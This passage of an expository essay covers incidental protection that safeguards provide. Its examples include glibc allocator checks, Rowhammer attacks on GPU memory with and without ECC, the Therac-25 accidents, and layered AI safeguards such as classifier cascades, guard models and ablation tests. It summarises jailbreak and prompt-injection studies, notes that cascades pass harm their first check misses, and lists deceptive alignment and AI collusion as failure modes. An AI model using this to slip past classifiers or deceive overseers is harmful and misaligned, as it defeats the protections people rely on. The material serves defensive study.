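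A third protection partly restores what was lost and is partly new. The allocator keeps free blocks in lists, some linked in both directions and some in only one. Itkin (2020), in *Add Safe-Linking to fastbins and tcache*, notes that glibc already protected the two-way lists against tampering, but not the one-way lists, which include the cache. His patch disguises the links with a random value so that an attacker can't easily redirect them. Some one-way lists predate the cache and had never had such protection. But the cache also accepts blocks too large for those older lists, and these blocks would previously have gone into protected lists.

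Users of long-lived Linux versions waited much longer for this protection. In August 2020, O'Donell (2020) asked Red Hat to add it to the older glibc in Enterprise Linux 8, and Red Hat shipped it in May 2023.

### Why the settings looked the same

Unlike `mitigations=off`, both bypasses left the safeguard on. An OpenBSD administrator who had turned on wiping would have found the option still on, and it would have worked for every program that freed its memory normally. In glibc 2.26, the old test for double frees was still in the code. Both safeguards still stopped the same errors in the requests they received, but they received fewer requests.

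A deliberate error sent along the same route as real requests would have revealed the loss in glibc. One of the test programs that Delorie added in 2018 does this by requesting 32 bytes and freeing them twice. The test fails if the library doesn't stop the program. Running the same few lines on versions 2.25 and 2.26 would have shown the difference before 2.26 was released.

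## Hardware that contained other faults: memory error correction and the Therac-25 interlocks

Hardware can also stop faults that begin elsewhere in a machine. Error-correcting memory repairs bits that flip by chance and hinders attackers who flip bits on purpose. Many graphics cards run with error correction off because it takes up memory and slows them down. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine of the 1980s, gave six patients massive overdoses. It lacked the independent hardware interlocks that had made a software fault harmless on an earlier model.

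### How memory repairs itself

Computer memory holds each bit as a small electric charge. Stray radiation or a weak memory cell occasionally turns a 0 into a 1 or the reverse. Error-correcting code (ECC) guards against this by storing extra check bits with the data and using them to test the data on every read.

A toy version stores each bit as four copies, so that the only valid patterns are 0000 and 1111. Suppose the memory should hold 0000:

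- After one flip it holds 0100. The nearest valid pattern is 0000, so the memory repairs the error.
- After two flips it holds 0110, which is equally far from both valid patterns. The memory can only report an error.
- After three flips it holds 0111. The nearest valid pattern is now 1111, so the memory "repairs" the data to the wrong value and reports a success.

Real codes need far fewer check bits, but the common kind gives the same result. It repairs one flipped bit, detects two and can fail at three. That is plenty for random errors, since two of them rarely land in the same small piece of data.

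Rowhammer is a way of deliberately causing bit flips. Memory cells sit in rows, and each time the chip opens a row to read it, the neighbouring rows lose a little charge. The chip regularly refreshes every row, but a program that opens the same row many thousands of times between refreshes can flip bits in the neighbouring rows. The program never accesses those bits directly, so memory page permissions don't stop it.

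Manufacturers have built a defence called target row refresh into memory chips. It detects rows that a program opens unusually often and refreshes their neighbours early. Attackers get around it by opening more rows than it can track. ECC can still repair the resulting bit flip, because it works the same way whatever caused the error.

### One flipped bit in an AI model

In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) were the first to make Rowhammer work on a separate graphics card. Graphics processors (GPUs) do much of the computation for AI models, and cloud companies sometimes let several customers take turns on one card. The researchers assumed that the card was shared in this way and that ECC was off.

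The researchers hammered four banks (sections of memory) on each of three NVIDIA cards, for 30 hours per bank. The A6000, a workstation card with GDDR6 memory, produced eight bit flips. The RTX 3080, a laptop card that also has GDDR6, produced none. The A100, a server card with a different type of memory that has error correction built into the chip, also produced none.

Eight flips in 120 hours sounds harmless, but their position matters. An AI model consists largely of weights, the numbers it learned in training. Many models store each weight in 16 bits: one for the sign, five for an exponent e and ten for a fraction m. The size of the weight is normally

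2^(e − 15) × (1 + m/1024).

For any weight smaller than 2, the top bit of the exponent is 0. Flipping it to 1 adds 16 to the exponent, which multiplies the weight by 2^16, or 65,536. A weight of 0.01 becomes about 655.

The researchers tried this on five image-recognition models. One such flip cut ResNet50's accuracy from 80.26% to 0.02%, worse than guessing among the test's 1,000 categories. The other four models did about as badly. These are the worst results from 50 attempts per model, each on a different weight, though eight attempts were enough to destroy more than 99% of the average accuracy. Flips in the fraction hardly mattered, and none of the flips they found hit the top exponent bit in models that use 32 bits per weight.

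All eight errors were single flips, so ECC would have repaired every one of them.

### Why the cards ran without it

ECC is optional on the A6000. Lin and colleagues write that systems disable it by default because it stores its check bits in a separate part of the card's ordinary memory, which slows the card and uses 6.5% of its capacity (about 3 of 48 gigabytes). In their measurements, ECC reduced memory bandwidth by up to 12% and slowed AI programs by 3–10%. Amazon's and Google's clouds let customers turn ECC off.

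The motive for switching off error correction was therefore to avoid its overhead, and someone who considered only random errors could reasonably decide to do so. A rare bit flip in a video frame does no lasting harm. Before 2025, nobody had shown that Rowhammer worked on these cards, so the decision seemed to sacrifice little protection.

Researchers had long discussed ECC as a defence against Rowhammer on ordinary servers, and manufacturers adopted it as one after GPUHammer. NVIDIA confirmed the finding in July 2025, as SecurityWeek reported, and told customers to make sure ECC was on. TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack* lists seven product families covered by the advice, from Volta to Blackwell. This added Rowhammer to D(s), the threats that ECC is officially meant to stop, without any change to the hardware.

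AMD followed in December with *GPUHammer* (2025), a bulletin on its own GDDR6 products. It says that ECC will detect the corruption and either fix or report it. It omits the third outcome in the toy example, where the memory repairs the data incorrectly.

### The objection that ECC does not stop Rowhammer

Researchers had demonstrated that outcome years earlier. *Exploiting Correcting Codes*, by Cojocar, Razavi and colleagues, describes the common belief at the time that ECC would limit Rowhammer to crashing machines. In 2019 they refuted it with an attack called ECCploit, which combined several flips in one piece of data so that the memory accepted the result. They first had to find out how the manufacturers' codes worked, which involved freezing memory chips and sticking syringe needles into a socket, according to *ECCploit*, an account by their research group, VUSec.

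ECCploit worked on DDR3, an old type of server memory, but later attacks reached newer types. According to *ECC.fail*, which attacked Intel servers with DDR4, Intel's error-correcting code often makes a wrong repair after only two bit flips. The Phoenix attack flipped bits in DDR5 memory despite the chips' built-in error correction. The Hacker News' *RowHammer Attack* (2025) quotes the Phoenix researchers' advice to triple the refresh rate, which stopped the flips on their test systems.

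ECC was the recommended defence for graphics cards for a little over a year. In April 2026 The Hacker News (2026) reported three new attacks, GPUBreach, GDDRHammer and GeForge, that did more than damage data. By corrupting the card's page tables, they could give an ordinary program control of the host computer. Enabling ECC still stopped all three.

*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) then introduced a much stronger hammering method. Earlier attacks on GPUs mostly opened decoy rows, to draw the chip's defence away from the rows that cause flips. The new method opened those rows more often and produced between 500 and 23,500 times as many flips as earlier attacks. It worked on four GDDR6 workstation cards, the A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000. The researchers found no flips on the newer GDDR6 cards they tried, or on cards with HBM or GDDR6X memory.

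The researchers first tested with ECC off. By the paper's averages, the 16 banks they hammered produced roughly 190,000 bit flips. ECC appears to protect data in units of 16 bytes, and 387 of these units contained two flips, while two contained three. ECC would have repaired more than 99% of the flips, but an attacker can choose to target the rare places where it fails.

The researchers then turned ECC on. They could do this only on the A6000, because the other three cards were in a cloud that didn't offer its customers the option. (The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports a takeover with ECC on for all four cards, which goes further than the experiments did.) Here are the results for the A6000:

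| | ECC off | ECC on |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | about 114,000 flips per gigabyte | 94 detected but not repaired and 1 wrongly repaired, in four banks |
| Time to find usable flips and take control | about 1 minute | about 4 days of preparation, then under 2 minutes |
| Crashes an attacker can force | not reported | about one an hour |

Detecting an error didn't always stop the attack, because the card takes about 10 milliseconds to stop all programs and a program can use the corrupted data in the meantime. Taking over the host this way also required the IOMMU, which limits the parts of the host's memory a device can reach, to be off. Many Ubuntu systems leave it disabled. The attack that used the wrongly repaired error worked even with the IOMMU on.

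The objection is therefore correct, but ECC still helps against Rowhammer. It stopped every attack on these cards published before August 2026, and it lengthened the GPUThor attack from about a minute to four days. An owner who turned ECC off to run AI programs up to 10% faster lost both protections.

ECC can also help detect attacks, because the card counts the errors it repairs and a sudden rise can reveal an attack in progress. With ECC off, bits still flip, but the card has no repairs to count. Lin and colleagues found that the count becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors. OSG (2026), a consortium that shares computing power among research institutions, summarises NVIDIA's newer guidance, which recommends watching the count and using ECC together with IOMMU isolation. OSG also warns against treating ECC as a complete defence.

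Stronger codes exist, but they would need even more memory and bandwidth. The Next Web reports that the researchers see no complete fix without new hardware. It adds that the simplest precaution, giving each untrusted customer a separate card, is expensive for companies that sell shared time on their cards.

### The Therac-25

The Therac-25, made by the state-owned company Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), treated cancer with either electrons or X-rays. The standard account is Leveson and Turner's *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993), which they pieced together from public documents.

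To produce X-rays, the machine fires a very strong electron beam at a metal target, and a cone-shaped filter then absorbs much of the output. Electron treatment uses a far weaker beam and no target. A turntable moves the right equipment into place for each treatment. The main danger is that the strong beam fires while the turntable is in the wrong position, because nothing then stands between the beam and the patient.

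The Therac-20, the predecessor of the Therac-25, was based on an older machine that worked without a computer. AECL and its French partner added a computer for convenience and kept the existing protections, including mechanical interlocks and independent circuits that monitored the electron beam and could prevent it from starting. AECL designed the Therac-25 for computer control from the beginning and left many of these checks to software. Eleven Therac-25 machines went into use in the United States and Canada.

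Leveson and Turner describe six accidents:

| Date | Place | Software fault | What happened to the patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | not established | lost a breast and the use of an arm |
| July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | not established | died of cancer in November, with severe radiation damage to the hip |
| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | not established at the time | survived with scarring and a minor disability |
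| March 1986 | Tyler, Texas | missed correction | died of the overdose five months later |
| April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | missed correction | died of the overdose within a month |
| January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | skipped check | died in April from complications of the overdose |

A typical single treatment delivered about 200 rads (the rad is an old unit of radiation dose). The first Tyler patient received an estimated 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second, on a spot about a centimetre wide.

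### How the March 1986 overdose happened

The operator in Tyler was experienced and typed quickly. She meant to give electron treatment:

1. She typed "x" for X-rays by mistake and filled in the rest of the form.
2. The software read the entry and began to set up the machine for the strong X-ray beam. Adjusting the magnets that steer the beam took about eight seconds.
3. She noticed the mistake, moved the cursor back up, changed the "x" to "e" and returned to the bottom of the screen before the eight seconds were over.
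4. The software was supposed to check for changes while it adjusted the magnets. But it cleared a marker too early and stopped checking after the first magnet, so it missed her correction.
5. A separate part of the program did read the corrected entry and moved the turntable to the electron position.
6. The screen showed that the machine was ready, and she turned on the beam. It had X-ray strength and no target or filter in its path.
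7. The machine paused and displayed "Malfunction 54". The dose reading was far too low, because the strong beam had overwhelmed the sensors. She pressed the key to proceed, and the patient received a second shot.

Other safeguards were missing that day. The video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken, so the operator did not see or hear the patient's distress.

AECL's engineers couldn't reproduce the error at first. After the second accident, the hospital's physicist and the operator realised that the error depended on how fast she edited the form, and then reproduced it.

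### Blown fuses on the Therac-20

News of the accidents reached Frank Borger, a physicist at a radiation therapy centre in Chicago that used a Therac-20. Whenever a new class of students started to use the machine, fuses blew and breakers tripped, sometimes three times a week. Then the trouble would disappear for months.

Borger found that the students made many typing mistakes and corrected them in unusual ways. By trying different sequences of edits, he traced the blown fuses on the Therac-20 to the same fault that had caused the Tyler accidents on the Therac-25. The two machines shared some software, but the Therac-20's protective circuits kept the beam from starting, so the centre lost only a few fuses and some time.

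As with retpoline, whether this protection was incidental depends on how broadly one describes the threat. If the interlocks were meant to prevent a dangerous combination of beam and equipment, whatever the cause, then guarding against software faults was part of their job. But the older design had no computer, so its engineers could hardly have been thinking of typing errors and a marker cleared too early. Someone who listed the hardware failures and operator mistakes that the interlocks handled, and made the software handle each one instead, would have missed faults in the software itself.

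That omission appears in AECL's own safety analysis of March 1983. Leveson and Turner report that the company assumed testing had reduced programming errors and excluded any that remained. It considered that the computer might select the wrong energy, but only because of component failures or random disturbances. It put the probability of this at 0.00000000001, with no apparent justification.

### Why AECL left the interlocks out

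The evidence that AECL wanted to save money is thin. Leveson and Turner write that the company used the computer's ability to control and monitor the hardware and decided not to duplicate all the existing protections. They add that companies increasingly considered hardware interlocks not worth the expense, or trusted software too much, but this comment is about the industry, and they don't say which explanation applies to AECL.

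The safety analysis supports the second explanation. A company that leaves software faults out of its calculations will see a hardware interlock as a wasteful duplicate, even if it is cheap. Cost may well have mattered too. Leveson explains in *Medical Devices* that information about how AECL developed and managed the software is incomplete because there was never an official investigation.

The Therac-20's safe record must have encouraged this trust. Software from that machine had run for years without hurting anyone, but this was because the protective circuits had prevented harm, and a blown fuse would reveal that only if someone investigated why it had blown. There is no sign that AECL knew about the fuses when it designed the Therac-25. Testing the software with the protective circuits disconnected and no patient in the room could have revealed the fault, if the tester typed as carelessly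 as a new student.

### Repairing the fault or restoring the barrier

AECL immediately responded to the Tyler accidents by telling hospitals to remove the cap from the cursor-up key and tape the key's contacts open. This prevented the particular edit that had caused the overdoses.

The January 1987 accident in Yakima had a different cause. During treatment setup, the software checked the turntable's position only if a number stored in a single byte was not zero. It added one to the number on each pass. A byte can hold only 256 values, so on every 256th pass the number returned to zero and the software skipped the check. If the operator pressed the "set" button at that moment, the beam could come on with the turntable in a position meant only for aiming a light at the patient.

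Taping down a key could do nothing about that. An interlock that checks that the turntable's position matches the beam would have stopped both overdoses, even with nobody aware of either fault. After pressure from American and Canadian regulators, AECL agreed in 1987 to add hardware protections, including a circuit that shuts off the beam after a single excessive pulse, independently of the computer.

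Leveson and Turner note that most computer-related accidents come from wrong or missing requirements, and that coding errors like those in the Therac-25 are unusual. An interlock also helps when the requirements are at fault, provided that the people who specify it haven't made the same wrong assumption.

### Faults that a safeguard keeps out of sight

ECC and the Therac-20's interlocks both made a weakness look smaller than it was. The interlocks hid a fault that an operator could trigger by careless typing, so removing them was dangerous from the first day of use. Weak memory cells are dangerous mainly when somebody attacks them, and a card could run without ECC for years before that happened. An owner can turn ECC back on by changing a setting and restarting, if the cloud provider allows it, whereas AECL had to refit machines that hospitals were already using.

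The tests found no bit flips on the A100, but this result is hard to interpret because faults may have been hidden here too. Lin and colleagues note that the A100's memory may resist Rowhammer, or that the error correction inside its chips may have repaired single flips before the researchers could see them. A designer who took the result as proof that the memory was sound, and removed the correction to save space, would be making the same mistake as someone who took the Therac-20's record as proof that its software was safe without the interlocks.

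On the A6000, ECC counts the errors it corrects. The Therac-20's blown fuses were also a record of faults, but the staff treated them as a nuisance until Borger connected them with the deaths in Texas. In *The Therac-25*, an article written 30 years after the accidents, Leveson observes that where engineers still use hardware backups, software often controls them. Such a backup may no longer be independent, because it can fail together with the software it is supposed to check.

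## The layers around an AI model, their cost and their overlap

Companies that run AI models surround them with several layers of safeguards. Some of these layers are AI models themselves, so they may miss the same things. Classifiers were expensive at first, but Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has since made its own far cheaper. Researchers often switch off one layer to see what it contributes, but they rarely measure anything other than the attacks its designers had in mind.

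### What each layer does

An ordinary chatbot has only some of the layers in the table. An agent, a model that uses tools such as a web browser to carry out a task, can have all of them, and several apply again each time it acts. The harness is the software that gives the model its tools, and the system prompt is the model's standing instructions. The chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts.

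| Layer | Built to | Can also stop |
|---|---|---|
| Input classifier | block requests for dangerous material | persistent attackers, since each blocked request leaves a record |
| System prompt | keep the model to its job | misuse that nobody listed, as when an assistant for train tickets declines to write malware |
| Trained refusal | make the model turn down harmful requests | harmful instructions in a web page or file that the input classifier never reads |
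| Harness limits | give the agent only the tools and time it needs | a runaway agent, or a hijacked one that lacks the tool for the attack |
| Review of actions | have a person or a second model approve irreversible steps | honest mistakes, such as deleting the wrong folder |
| Output classifier | block dangerous material in answers | dangerous material that the model produces by accident |
| Monitoring of the chain of thought | catch a model that plans to deceive its overseers | misunderstandings of the task |
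| Sandbox and network limits | confine the programs that the agent runs | stolen data leaving the machine after every other layer has missed the theft |

The entries in the right-hand column follow from how the layers work, and researchers have measured few of them. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) recommends many of these layers as a minimum for agents, including safety training, sandboxing, a log of all actions and human review of irreversible ones. It also sorts published defences into a grid of 28 kinds of threat and finds none for seven of them. But the grid uses the coverage claimed for each defence, so it mostly shows D(s), the threats the designers had in mind.

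Layers can also depend on each other, as the SWAPGS defence depended on a register write. Some harnesses label incoming text with its source, such as another agent or a tool. *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* (2026) argues that marking a channel as a possible source of malicious text helps the model recognise an attack. If so, deleting the label to save space would weaken the model's trained refusal without changing the model. The experiment used the combination of attack and model on which three harnesses had differed most, so it can show that labels sometimes matter but not how often.

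### The price of a classifier

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes two classifiers, one for requests and one for answers. The classifiers defend against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model ignore its safeguards. The researchers wrote a "constitution" listing permitted and forbidden content about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and trained the classifiers on AI-generated examples of both.

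Invited attackers spent more than 3,000 hours on the first version of Anthropic's constitutional classifiers without finding a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on most of the dangerous questions in a field. But that version refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for practical use. An improved version, which covered only chemical weapons, raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by an estimated 23.7%. In automated tests, it cut the share of jailbreak attempts that succeeded from 86% to less than 5%. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that participants in a bug bounty programme found one universal jailbreak.

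Almost a quarter more computing on every request is a good reason to look for something cheaper. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, compare the earlier design with three successors:

| System | Computing, earlier design = 100 | Serious weaknesses found | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
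| One classifier that reads question and answer together | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The last system needs 3.5% as much computing as the earlier classifiers. If those classifiers still added about 24% to the computing needed to run the model, the last system would add less than 1%. This is a rough estimate because the systems guarded different models.

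The improvement in refusals is smaller than the paper's comparison suggests. The paper compares 0.05% with the 0.38 percentage points reported in 2025, but the earlier design refused only 0.073% when the researchers rebuilt it with new thresholds. The two intermediate systems refused even less than the final one. The counts of weaknesses are also too small to rank the three successors. Expert attackers outside the main programme found universal jailbreaks for the cascade of two classifiers, though this took considerable effort and automated tools. Nobody found one for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours of attempts.

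### How a cascade works

In a cascade, a cheap first check decides what an expensive second check gets to see. Anthropic's final system works like this:

1. While the model writes its answer, a probe reads the model's internal calculations and keeps a running score of how harmful the exchange looks. The probe is a simple formula that the researchers trained on examples.
2. If the score stays low, the user receives the answer and the second check never runs.
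3. If the score crosses a threshold, a separate classifier based on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 examines the exchange.
4. The system combines the two scores, giving slightly more weight to the probe's, and blocks the answer if the result is too high.

The first check, a probe, can be overcautious because a false alarm leads to a second check, not a refusal. In a trial on real traffic in December 2025, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second check. The whole system flagged 0.05% of all exchanges for refusal, or about one in 110 of those the probe had sent on.

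In the earlier cascade, the first check was a small classifier that used a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. The total was 1/3 + 1/10, or 0.43 of the compute needed to run the second check on everything, and the first check accounted for 77% of that total. A probe uses almost no extra compute because the model has already done the calculations. If it passes on 5.5% of traffic, the total drops to about 0.055, an eighth of the earlier figure, which matches the reduction that Cunningham and colleagues report.

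But a cascade can stop only threats that trigger its first check, the probe, even if the second classifier could recognise more. As with the fast path through glibc's thread cache, the slower check is still on but receives fewer requests. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI also uses a two-stage system, whose first check is based on topic. In one version, it tests only whether the content is related to biology, so a dangerous question about anything else never reaches the second stage.

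The tests with human attackers cover this risk only for weapons questions, where the cascade did at least as well as the systems it replaced. The larger classifier might have caught other kinds of harm when it read everything, and the tests don't measure the loss of that protection. This loss may be small, because the designers trained these classifiers to let permitted content through. A classifier that rarely flags harmless questions probably provides less incidental protection than a crude one.

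New hardware could also reduce the delay that guard models add. In *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026) of the chip company Exstill claim that their design would let a small guard model return a verdict in a millisecond or less, 38 to 39 times faster than on NVIDIA's B300. Exstill measured the B300's speed but only estimated that of its own chip, which nobody has manufactured yet.

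### Independent and overlapping layers

How much a second layer adds depends on whether it misses the same requests as the first. Suppose two layers see the same harmful requests and miss the shares p₁ and p₂ of them. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the share that gets past both as

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between the two layers' misses. It is 0 if the layers are independent and 1 if they always miss the same requests. Here is the result for 1,000 harmful requests when each layer misses 10%:

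| | Independent (ρ = 0) | Partly overlapping (ρ = 0.5) | Identical (ρ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get past both layers | 10 | 55 | 100 |
| Get past the one that is left after a removal | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Increase | tenfold | 1.8 times | none |

Removing a layer reduces protection most when it is independent of the others. If two layers are identical, removing one doesn't reduce protection, so a company that measured this would have good reason to drop the more expensive one.

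The table covers only one kind of threat. Suppose the expensive layer also catches 800 out of 1,000 attempts to extract customers' private data, while the cheap one catches none. Removing the expensive layer would then raise the number of successful attempts from 200 to 1,000. A company that tested only the kind of request in the table would see 100 get through both before and after the removal, and would conclude that it had lost no protection.

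When a model has many layers of protection, tests can miss the loss of one because failures are so rare. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, by Dung and Mai (2025), gives the example of ten independent techniques that each fail with a probability of 0.1. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases. Removing one makes total failure ten times more likely, or once in a billion cases, but a test with a million requests would almost certainly find no failures either way. If the techniques always fail together, the probability of failure is 0.1 whether there are ten of them or one.

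Real layers are rarely fully independent because some requests are hard for all of them. If two layers each miss 2% of easy requests and 18% of hard ones, and half of all requests are hard, each layer misses 10% on average. If their misses are otherwise independent, both layers miss 0.02 × 0.02 of the easy requests and 0.18 × 0.18 of the hard ones, which is 16.4 in every 1,000 requests overall. Full independence would predict 10. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, applies the same reasoning, which goes back to Eckhardt and Lee, to AI models that write, defend and test software. He proposes dividing the observed rate of joint failure by the rate that independence would predict. The ratio here is 1.64, and any ratio above 1 means that the layers fail together more often than independent layers would.

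People share blind spots too. Ghanem cites an experiment in which Knight and Leveson compared 27 programs that different people had written independently to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. However, layers deliberately designed to work differently can in principle do better than independent ones, because one may be strong where the other is weak.

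Anthropic's classifiers provide some evidence of this. The probe and the Haiku-based classifier agreed less about which jailbreak attempts were harmful than two classifiers did. Combining the probe with the classifier also blocked more attacks than combining two classifiers, and used less compute. The researchers had trained the probe and the classifiers on similar data, so reading the model's internal calculations seems to add information that reading the text doesn't. They chose the best mix of scores on the same data they used for the comparison, which slightly overstates how well the combinations work.

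### Training methods with shared weaknesses

The layer that the table calls trained refusal may itself combine several methods. Dung and Mai ask whether such methods would fail under the same conditions. They take seven alignment techniques, ways of making an AI system do what people intend, and compare them with seven "failure modes", conditions under which a technique might not keep the system safe:

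- Developers are unwilling or unable to accept the extra cost of safety.
- AI capabilities become extreme or rise suddenly.
- Early in training, the system learns to pretend that it shares its developers' goals.
- AI systems that should check each other work together against people.
- Training on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, makes the system behave badly in general.
- Judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it.
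- The system draws dangerous lessons from its safety training when it meets new situations.

Three of the techniques fit easily into the way companies already train models. One uses human ratings of the model's answers, another uses ratings by a second AI, and the third lets a weaker system supervise a stronger one. According to Dung and Mai's analysis, all three are open to every failure mode but the first, except that human ratings are not open to collusion between AI systems. A developer who chose techniques by price could therefore end up with three that fail together.

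Two expensive techniques, Scientist AI and iterated amplification, share fewer of these weaknesses. Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals. In iterated amplification, a person repeatedly breaks hard tasks into parts for weaker AIs and then trains a stronger one on the results. The main weakness of both techniques is the first on the list, since a developer under competitive pressure may not pay for them.

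The remaining two layers, debate and representation engineering, complement each other. In debate, two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge, which may expose a system that only pretends to be aligned. Representation engineering finds and changes the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty. It doesn't depend on people being able to judge the model's work, but a deceptive system might evade it.

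The argument is theoretical, with no experiments, and its authors call their analysis "highly exploratory and uncertain". Some of their classifications are debatable. For example, they name dangerous generalisation as a key failure mode of representation engineering in their detailed discussion, but say in their summary that the technique isn't prone to it. Two techniques that share a failure mode also won't necessarily fail in the same case, because a failure mode makes failure possible, not certain. The authors deliberately left out monitoring and other layers around a finished model, which may have different weaknesses.

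### A stack of seven layers under attack

In August 2026, Alotaibi and Ahmed published measurements of such layers in combination. They put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open model, and attacked it with 100 harmful requests, using automated methods that adapted to each defence. They repeated every test three times. They also sent 100 harmless prompts that resembled the harmful ones and counted how many went unanswered.

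| Safeguards in place | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 8% |
| Check for odd characters or words | 74% | 8% |
| Filter for improbable text | 72% | 8% |
| Probe early in the model | 75% | 15% |
| Probe in the middle of the model | 73% | 26% |
| System prompt that encourages refusal | 75% | 39% |
| Majority vote over altered copies of the prompt | 65% | 20% |
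| Guard model (a classifier) | 3% | 26% |
| All except the guard model | 57.3% | 82% |
| All seven | 2.3% | 83% |

The guard model provided nearly all the protection. Removing it raised the attack success rate from 2.3% to 57.3%. It is also an obvious target for savings because, at 8 billion weights, it is larger than the 7-billion-weight model it protects. A company that removed it to annoy its users less would have gained almost nothing, since refusals of harmless prompts fell by only one percentage point.

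The researchers also checked whether tests of single layers can predict how a whole stack performs. They tested the six layers other than the guard model separately and counted the harmful requests that beat all six. This count predicted that 47.3% of attacks would succeed against the six layers combined, but 57.3% did. The best of the six let through 64.7% by itself, so combining them gave less than half of the predicted improvement.

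They attribute the gap to interactions between the layers, but chance may explain much of it. An attack that works once may fail the next time, even on an unprotected model, so some requests fail in one of the six separate tests by chance. The check for odd text and the filter for improbable text blocked none of these attacks, so they had little room to interact, yet the pair still showed a gap of about seven points. The prediction is too optimistic whatever the cause.

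The result for harmless prompts is stronger evidence that the layers interact. In separate tests, the seven layers refused 60% of these prompts between them, but the full stack refused 83%, with the same gap in all three repeats. No layer refused the additional 23 prompts by itself. Two of the layers change what the model receives, one by adding instructions and the other by altering the prompt, and together they seem to cause refusals that neither causes alone.

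Some of the five safeguards that look useless in the table work against other attacks, so removing all five to save money could reduce protection. The filter for improbable text stopped every prompt from an older kind of attack, though the guard model stopped nearly all of those as well. A second kind of adaptive attack, which made far fewer attempts, succeeded 22% of the time against the unprotected model, 19% against the guard model and 7% against the system prompt that encourages refusal. That system prompt made no difference to the first adaptive attack, but it was the most effective single layer against the second. It also had the highest refusal rate of the single layers.

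The study used two small, older models and single-message attacks, so its figures may not apply to the much larger models that companies sell today. On the second model, Llama-2, no attack got past the full stack in 300 attempts, but the stack also refused every harmless prompt. Without the guard model, 6.3% of attacks on Llama-2 succeeded, compared with a predicted 1.3%. An automated grader decided which attacks had succeeded, but one author checked a sample by hand and counted more successes than the grader had. The seven layers don't include a sandbox, a review of actions or a chain-of-thought monitor.

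### Switching off one layer at a time

*Deletion Is Not Substitution* (2026) examined 19 layered defences and found that the developers of 16 had measured each part's contribution by removing or isolating it. Developers usually switch off one stage, rerun the same benchmark and credit the stage with whatever detection is lost. A jailbreak benchmark shows how many jailbreaks the stage stopped, but not whether it also stopped leaks of private data or an agent's honest mistakes.

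Sharma and colleagues ran a similar test, adding layers one at a time and using a sample of prompts from their human attackers. About 16% of these prompts succeeded against a model with no safety training and 14% against one with it. Adding an input classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding an output classifier as well reduced it to 0.5%. Removing the output classifier would therefore let through four times as many of these attacks. The figures don't show what would happen if the safety training were removed but the classifiers kept, and every prompt in the sample was about weapons.

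An earlier layer can also hide what a later one does. *MutMem* (2026) tested a defence against false information that an attacker plants in an AI agent's memory. The first layer removed all the planted text from what the agent retrieved, so the last layer had nothing to stop. The paper rightly draws no conclusion about the last layer, but a less careful reader could take its inactivity as proof that the agent doesn't need it.

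Better tools for such tests now exist. *NRT-Bench* (2026) simulates a control room in which AI agents operate a plant while an attacker tries to mislead them. Researchers can switch ten protective layers on and off, within listed dependencies between the layers, and can start from normal operation or from accidents of increasing severity. They could remove a layer meant to protect against attackers and see whether the agents then handle an ordinary accident worse.

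*One Risk Down, Another Up* (2025), the closest published work on effects outside a safeguard's purpose, warns that adding a defence against one risk can increase others. For example, a model that has become better at refusing harmful instructions may reveal private data more easily. The paper recommends checking many risks whenever a company adds a defence. None of the tests described here does this when a company removes one, so nobody knows how much incidental protection the layers around AI models provide.

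## Cheaper settings for AI models: shorter reasoning, compression and later filtering

A company can make an AI model cheaper or faster without removing any of the safeguards around it. It can shorten the model's reasoning, compress the model by storing it in fewer bits, or send an answer to the user while a filter is still checking it. All three changes can weaken protection, though the evidence on shorter reasoning is mixed. Compression has unexpectedly restored knowledge that developers had deliberately removed. Cloud providers describe the drawbacks of later filtering in their own documentation.

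### Longer reasoning and resistance to attack

Models produce their chain of thought in tokens, pieces of text about as long as a short word, and each token takes time. Microsoft's *Performance and latency* gives the total time for a response as

time to first token + (time between tokens × number of tokens).

Anyone running a busy service has a good reason to keep reasoning short, because it delays the answer. If each token takes 20 milliseconds, 100 tokens of reasoning add two seconds and 16,000 add more than five minutes.

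Developers introduced long reasoning to make models better at hard problems. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) found in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* that it also made two of OpenAI's early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, harder to attack. The researchers hadn't trained the models to resist these attacks and only asked them to reason more, so the protection was incidental.

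In one test, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked stretch of text, which the attacker filled with examples of wrong behaviour, such as answering 42 to everything. The attack succeeded more often with more examples, but for any given number of examples, the success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. Another test used prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material that the model reads. The researchers added instructions to a web page telling the model to output "COMPROMISED", but this almost never worked when the model reasoned for long enough.

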